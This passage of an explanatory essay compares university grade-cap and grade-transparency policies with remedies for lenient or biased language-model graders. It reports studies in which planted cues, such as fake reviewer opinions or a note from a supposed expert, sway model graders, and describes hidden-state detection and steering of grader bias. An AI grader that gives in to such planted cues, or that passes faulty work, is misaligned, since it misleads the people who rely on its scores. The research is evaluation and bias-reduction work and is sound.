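The cap lowered grades by 0.17 points. The share of straight A's in the capped departments fell by 14 percentage points, from about 29%. Teachers gave more B's instead, but hardly any more grades of C-minus or below. From spring 2006, the averages rose slightly above the limit again.

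Students reacted much as the theories of grade inflation predict. Their ratings of teachers in the capped departments fell by 0.11 on a four-point scale, and the share who would not recommend the teacher rose from 5% to just over 7%. This is good evidence that grades affect ratings, because a college rule changed the grades and the teaching presumably stayed much the same. Relative to the other departments, enrolment in the capped courses also fell by about 17%, and the number of students majoring in those departments by about 26%. (Butcher and colleagues give these as differences in logarithms, 18.6% and 30%.) The capped departments lost fewer students than these figures suggest, because a student who moved from a capped department to an uncapped one counts twice, as a loss for the first and a gain for the second.

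The cap lowered some students' grades more than others'. Grades fell by 0.36 points for Black students and by 0.30 for students with the lowest verbal test scores. If nearly everyone had been getting an A, the cap may have revealed differences that lenient grading had hidden. But pressure over grades may also have harmed some students' work, and the data don't distinguish between these explanations.

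Harvard's faculty voted 458 to 201 in May 2026 for a different kind of limit, which starts in autumn 2027. A course with $n$ students may give at most

$$0.2\,n + 4$$

Harvard's faculty voted to cap A's in each course at 20% of students plus four, which allows six in a seminar of ten (60%) and 34 in a lecture of 150 (23%). Harvard FAS reports that supporters expect A's to fall to about a third of letter grades, which is what the formula gives if courses average 30 students and use their full allowance. The faculty also voted 498 to 157 to award honours by students' average percentile rank in their courses instead of GPA. Courses can avoid the cap by grading only "satisfactory" or "unsatisfactory".

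In a student survey, 85% of respondents opposed the cap, according to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Faculty Approve a Cap on A Grades*. Richard Thomas, a classicist, warned that it would breed competition in small classes, although the four extra A's make the cap most generous there. Harvard's decision not to limit A-minuses may be a bigger weakness. A teacher could give an A-minus to everyone who just misses an A, whereas teachers at Wellesley had to give some B's to bring the average down.

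At all three colleges, grades fell before any limit took effect. Wellesley's dropped slightly while the faculty was debating the policy, and Harvard's fell after the dean urged restraint. Attention alone seems to lower grades for a while, but Princeton's experience since 2014 suggests that the effect doesn't last.

### Ranking instead of scoring

The closest equivalent for a model grader is to have it rank answers or choose the better of two, so that equal leniency toward every answer doesn't affect the result.

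For the same reason, a ranking can't show that overall quality has fallen. If every essay this year is worse than last year's, the ranking may look the same. Harvard's cap has the same limitation, since a weak class may receive as many A's as a strong one of the same size. A developer can get around this by including the same anchor items in each year's ranking. If new answers rank above them less often than last year's did, the work has got worse.

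Ranking also leaves favouritism in place. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five models pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one formatted with Markdown, a simple system for marking headings, lists and bold text. The models could declare a tie. The bias score was

$$b = P(\text{prefers formatted}) - P(\text{prefers plain})$$

It was between 0.68 and 0.76 for Claude Sonnet 4 and two Gemini models, 0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.10 for GPT-4o. Formatting can make an answer easier to read, but every model except GPT-4o preferred it more often than two human judges did. On the same 30 pairs, the two people preferred the formatted version 57% of the time, and those models preferred it 73% to 97% of the time.

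Comparing two answers can bias a grader towards whichever comes first. Soumik found almost no such bias when the two answers were identical. But *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that swapping the order changed between 12% and 32% of verdicts on a harder set of pairs. These results are compatible because Soumik's score subtracts preferences for the second answer from preferences for the first, while the other figure counts every changed verdict.

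### Publishing how strict each course is

A college can also leave grades alone and tell readers how to interpret them. When Cornell's Senate voted in April 1996 to report the median grade in each course, it wanted the medians printed on students' transcripts as well as published online. Employers would then see that a B-minus in a course with a C-plus median may be better than a B-plus in a course with an A median.

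Cornell had put courses' median grades online by 1998 but, for technical reasons, didn't add them to transcripts at the same time. Students could therefore find lenient courses easily, but employers couldn't see from a transcript that a student had chosen them. Bar and Zussman (2005), in *Quest for Knowledge and Pursuit of Grades*, studied more than 800,000 grades from 1990 to 2004. In intermediate and advanced courses offered once a year, the previous median had no detectable effect on enrolment before Cornell published the medians. Afterwards, a median one full grade higher was associated with 18% higher enrolment. Students looked at the medians most during course registration.

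Medians can also reflect good teaching, but that doesn't easily explain why the strongest students were less drawn to these courses.

The policy probably did little to raise average grades. Bar and Zussman simulated students moving to more lenient courses while teachers' standards stayed the same, and the average rose from 3.25 to 3.27, whereas the actual average rose by about 0.2 points between 1990 and 2004. The simulation is crude and doesn't account for any teachers who became more lenient to attract students. The policy seems to have done more harm to rankings. Among economics graduates, the gap between rankings by GPA and rankings adjusted for course leniency more than tripled.

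Cornell's experience is a poor test of the original idea because these studies cover only the half of the idea that helped students choose lenient courses. *Grade Information and Grade Inflation* (Bar, Kadiyali and Zussman, 2009) still describes the policy as partly implemented. *A Student's Plea for Grade Transparency* (Cornell Daily Sun, 2024) argues that the faculty later cut back the policy without studying whether medians on transcripts offset the effect on course choice.

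The equivalent for model graders would be to publish each grader's severity and error rates beside its scores. Readers could then discount a generous grader's results. But if readers ignored these figures, a developer could use the figures to pick the most generous grader, much as Cornell's students picked leniently graded courses.

### Hiding names, history and stakes

In peer review, hiding authors' names removes some of the advantage of famous and senior authors. For model graders, every experiment that scores the same work with and without a cue also tests blinding, because the version without the cue shows how a blind grader would score the work.

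Removing names usually changes a model's scores by only a fraction of a point. It wouldn't have helped with the two models Alharbi tested, which weren't affected by affiliations. Grading in a new conversation can help more, since GPT-5 judged its own programs much more accurately that way. Warnings about retraining or release are also easy to leave out, and grading doesn't require them.

Blinding may remove more harshness than leniency. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models with favourable and unfavourable versions of seven kinds of cue. On a scale from 1 to 10, unfavourable cues lowered the models' average scores by 0.36 to 0.94 points. Favourable cues raised them by 0.02 to 0.24 points, excluding two kinds that tended to lower scores instead. For example, Llama 3.1 8B gave an answer a lower score when a note claimed that 92% of reviewers had found it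 helpful. If favourable and unfavourable cues were equally common, hiding them would raise these graders' average scores.

A program can delete four of the seven cues, because they are separate from the answer:

- the name of the model that supposedly wrote it
- other reviewers' opinions
- a claim that the author revised it carefully
- the author's social group

Length, tone and citations are part of the answer itself. With Llama 3.1 8B, unfavourable changes to length lowered scores by 0.60 points and unfavourable changes to citations lowered them by 0.79, while changes in tone made almost no difference. Human checkers found that the length and tone changes hadn't affected quality, but they didn't check the citation changes, so some of that penalty may have been fair.

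Developers can convert all answers to plain text before grading, which would deal with the formatting bias. They can't standardise length or style without rewriting the work, so a grader may still favour writing that resembles its own. Blinding can also hide something that should count, such as whether an essay's author is still learning English.

### Telling the grader to check

Exam boards use rubrics, second markers and scripts of known quality, but the evidence that these keep human marking consistent is mixed. Markers of England's national tests became more accurate when experts checked their marking, though practice alone may explain the improvement. Model essays didn't stop examiners' marks for one piece of work from being influenced by the pieces next to it.

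Model graders often miss faults because they don't compare one part of the work with another. Alharbi therefore told two models to check the numbers in a paper's abstract against its results and tables, and the paper's claims about figures against the images. The share of planted errors they caught rose from 12.1% to 22.2%. Both models improved, whether or not they saw the figures.

This is a large improvement for little effort, but the models still missed 78% of the errors. The instructions described the kinds of error that Alharbi had planted, so they might help less with other kinds. Alharbi tested them only on papers with planted errors, so the experiment doesn't show how often they would lead a grader to report errors in a sound paper.

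Telling a grader to be strict is less useful. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, strict instructions lowered the average score from about 8.5 to 5.5 but did not remove the graders' biases. Unfavourable cues still lowered scores much more than favourable ones raised them.

Asking for more careful reasoning can help a grader choose between two answers. Soumik had models score the answers on five criteria, reasoning step by step, then repeat the comparison with the order reversed. Conflicting verdicts counted as a tie. This raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human preferences by 11.5 percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 7.5. Flash reached 71.0% agreement, slightly more than Claude, at about a fifteenth of the cost. The gains for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro were small and could be due to chance. Some of the improvement may come from declaring more ties, but reasoning without the reversed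 comparison still raised Claude's agreement by 7.3 points.

Reference answers address missing knowledge more directly. In the experiment with known benchmark answers, giving graders a reference more than doubled the gap between the scores of right and wrong answers. But somebody has to supply the reference, and many essays and research papers have no single right answer. Graders can also remain lenient when they have a reference. The graders of programming feedback saw a corrected program and still accepted most of the bad feedback.

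### Warning the grader about bias

*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) describes two ways to make a grader watch for its own bias. A developer can warn it about a particular bias in the prompt, or have it look for bias in its first judgment and then reconsider. Brown and colleagues tried similar methods, among others, against the note in which a supposed expert contradicts the grader. They tested four remedies on Claude Sonnet 4.6:

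- A one-line warning told it that earlier reviews might be unreliable and that it should reach its own conclusion.
- A checklist made it list the task's requirements and cite evidence for each.
- A set of lessons, which the researchers drew from its past gradings, told it to verify claims and follow the literal requirements.
- A second pass overturned any fail that didn't cite a specific fault.

| Remedy | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected |
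|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| One-line warning | 5% | 12% |
| Checklist | 16% | 19% |
| Lessons from past gradings | 8% | 13% |
| Second pass | 16% | 29% |

The warning worked best against false notes, but it also made the grader ignore notes that were right. Let $c$ be the share of contradicted verdicts that were correct to begin with. The warning then changes accuracy by

$$\Delta = 0.13\,c - 0.18\,(1-c)$$

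If a grader is right 75% of the time and the notes contradict every verdict, the warning adds about 5 percentage points. If $c$ is below 58%, the warning does more harm than good. A real expert would mostly contradict the grader's mistakes, so $c$ would be low and the warning would probably make the grading worse.

Some of the lost corrections did not reflect good judgment. Brown and colleagues found that only about a third of the helpful changes came from a better investigation. In the rest, the grader mostly gave in to a note that happened to be right. They also wrote the warning knowing what kind of note the grader had to resist, so it may protect less against other kinds of pressure.

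### Using several graders

A second opinion helps only if the graders make different mistakes. Suppose the errors in each grader's scores have variance $\sigma^2$ and the correlation between two graders' errors is $\rho$. The error in the average of $k$ graders then has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k}\left[1 + (k-1)\rho\right]$$

With $\rho = 0.5$, a second grader reduces the variance by 25%, while three more reduce it by only another 15% of the original variance. This fits *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), where the second grader reduced bias most and each additional one helped less. Groups whose members also used different prompts or scales did better. Averaging can't remove leniency that all the graders share.

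Voting can even make leniency worse. The table shows what happens if three independent graders each accept 96% of good work and 75% of bad work.

| Rule | Good work accepted | Bad work accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One grader decides | 96% | 75% |
| Majority of three | 99.5% | 84% |
| Any grader can reject | 88% | 42% |

When each grader is wrong more often than right, a majority vote is usually wrong too. Jain and colleagues found this problem with 14 graders of programming feedback, whose majority vote caught only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Rejecting an item if at least four graders rejected it raised this to 30.9% and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback.

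If each of the 14 graders had independently caught 25% of the invalid items, four or more would have agreed on about 48% of them. The actual figure was lower, which suggests that the graders often missed the same faults. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* also attributes the failure of its model juries to shared errors, and concludes that majority voting isn't a general remedy.

### Correcting the results afterwards

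When developers only want to know how often a system succeeds, they can leave the grader as it is and correct its pass rate with the formula for imperfect tests. Jain and colleagues extended this correction to many graders at once. They used the 196 pass rates that 14 graders gave 14 systems, along with some human labels, to estimate each system's true success rate and each grader's two error rates.

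When the method used human labels for five systems, its largest error in estimating a success rate was 1.2 percentage points. The largest error was 2.8 points for the best voting rule and 17.6 for the worst single grader. However, the researchers could check only six systems, all of which were right at least 86% of the time. The method also assumes that a grader's error rates are the same for every system, which wasn't true for the two models that answered biology questions.

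Statistical correction also improves only the totals. It can show that 50% of a set of answers are good when the grader passed 85%, but not which passes were mistakes. This makes it useful for a leaderboard, but not for marking a student's work or for a training method that needs a score for each answer.

### Looking inside the grader

Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, as the model reads a prompt. Xu and colleagues recorded these states while three open models graded the same answers with and without a cue. They used the differences between the two sets of states to calculate a typical direction of change, $v$, for each kind of cue. They could then measure how far a new prompt's hidden state lay in that direction.

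For Llama 3.1 8B, the detector predicted when an unfavourable cue would lower a score by at least one point, with an AUROC of 0.82 on three sets of questions that the researchers hadn't used to build it. A language model that looked for signs of bias in the text alone had an AUROC of 0.63.

The researchers also changed a hidden state $h$ directly:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Adding the direction ($\alpha > 0$) to the state for an ordinary answer made the grader score that answer as if the cue were present. Subtracting it ($\alpha < 0$) moved biased scores back towards normal. A random change of the same size had less than a tenth of the effect, so the direction seems to influence the score rather than just being a by-product of reading the cue.

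A developer could use the detector to send suspicious grades to a person, but only with access to the model's internal states, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't give their customers. The detector was trained to find scores that were too low, and nobody has yet shown that it can find scores that are too high.

### How strong is the evidence?

The table ranks the remedies by how well the evidence shows that they do what they are meant to do.

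| | Remedy | Reason for its place | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Removing irrelevant cues from the prompt | Paired tests on many models | Cues within the work remain |
| 2 | Limits on grades, for human teachers | Comparison group at Wellesley | Students avoid capped courses |
| 3 | Reference answers and statistical correction | Large gains, but on few tasks | People must supply answers or labels |
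| 4 | Instructions to cross-check | Gains in both models tested | Most errors missed, false alarms unknown |
| 5 | Several graders | Results depend on the voting rule | Graders share mistakes |
| 6 | Warnings about bias | One model and one kind of note | Good advice is lost too |
| 7 | Monitoring hidden states | Few models, and only for low scores | Needs access to the model |
| 8 | Publishing course medians | Only half of the policy tested | Students sought out lenient courses |

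The best-supported remedy for lenient model graders is to remove cues they react to, such as a name or a warning. But this doesn't help graders notice faults they would otherwise miss, which may be their biggest problem. Missed faults, without any such cue, account for much of the leniency towards computer-use agents and faulty feedback. Reference answers and instructions to cross-check are more likely to help there. A test of both on the same work, including plenty of sound work to reveal false alarms, would be especially useful.
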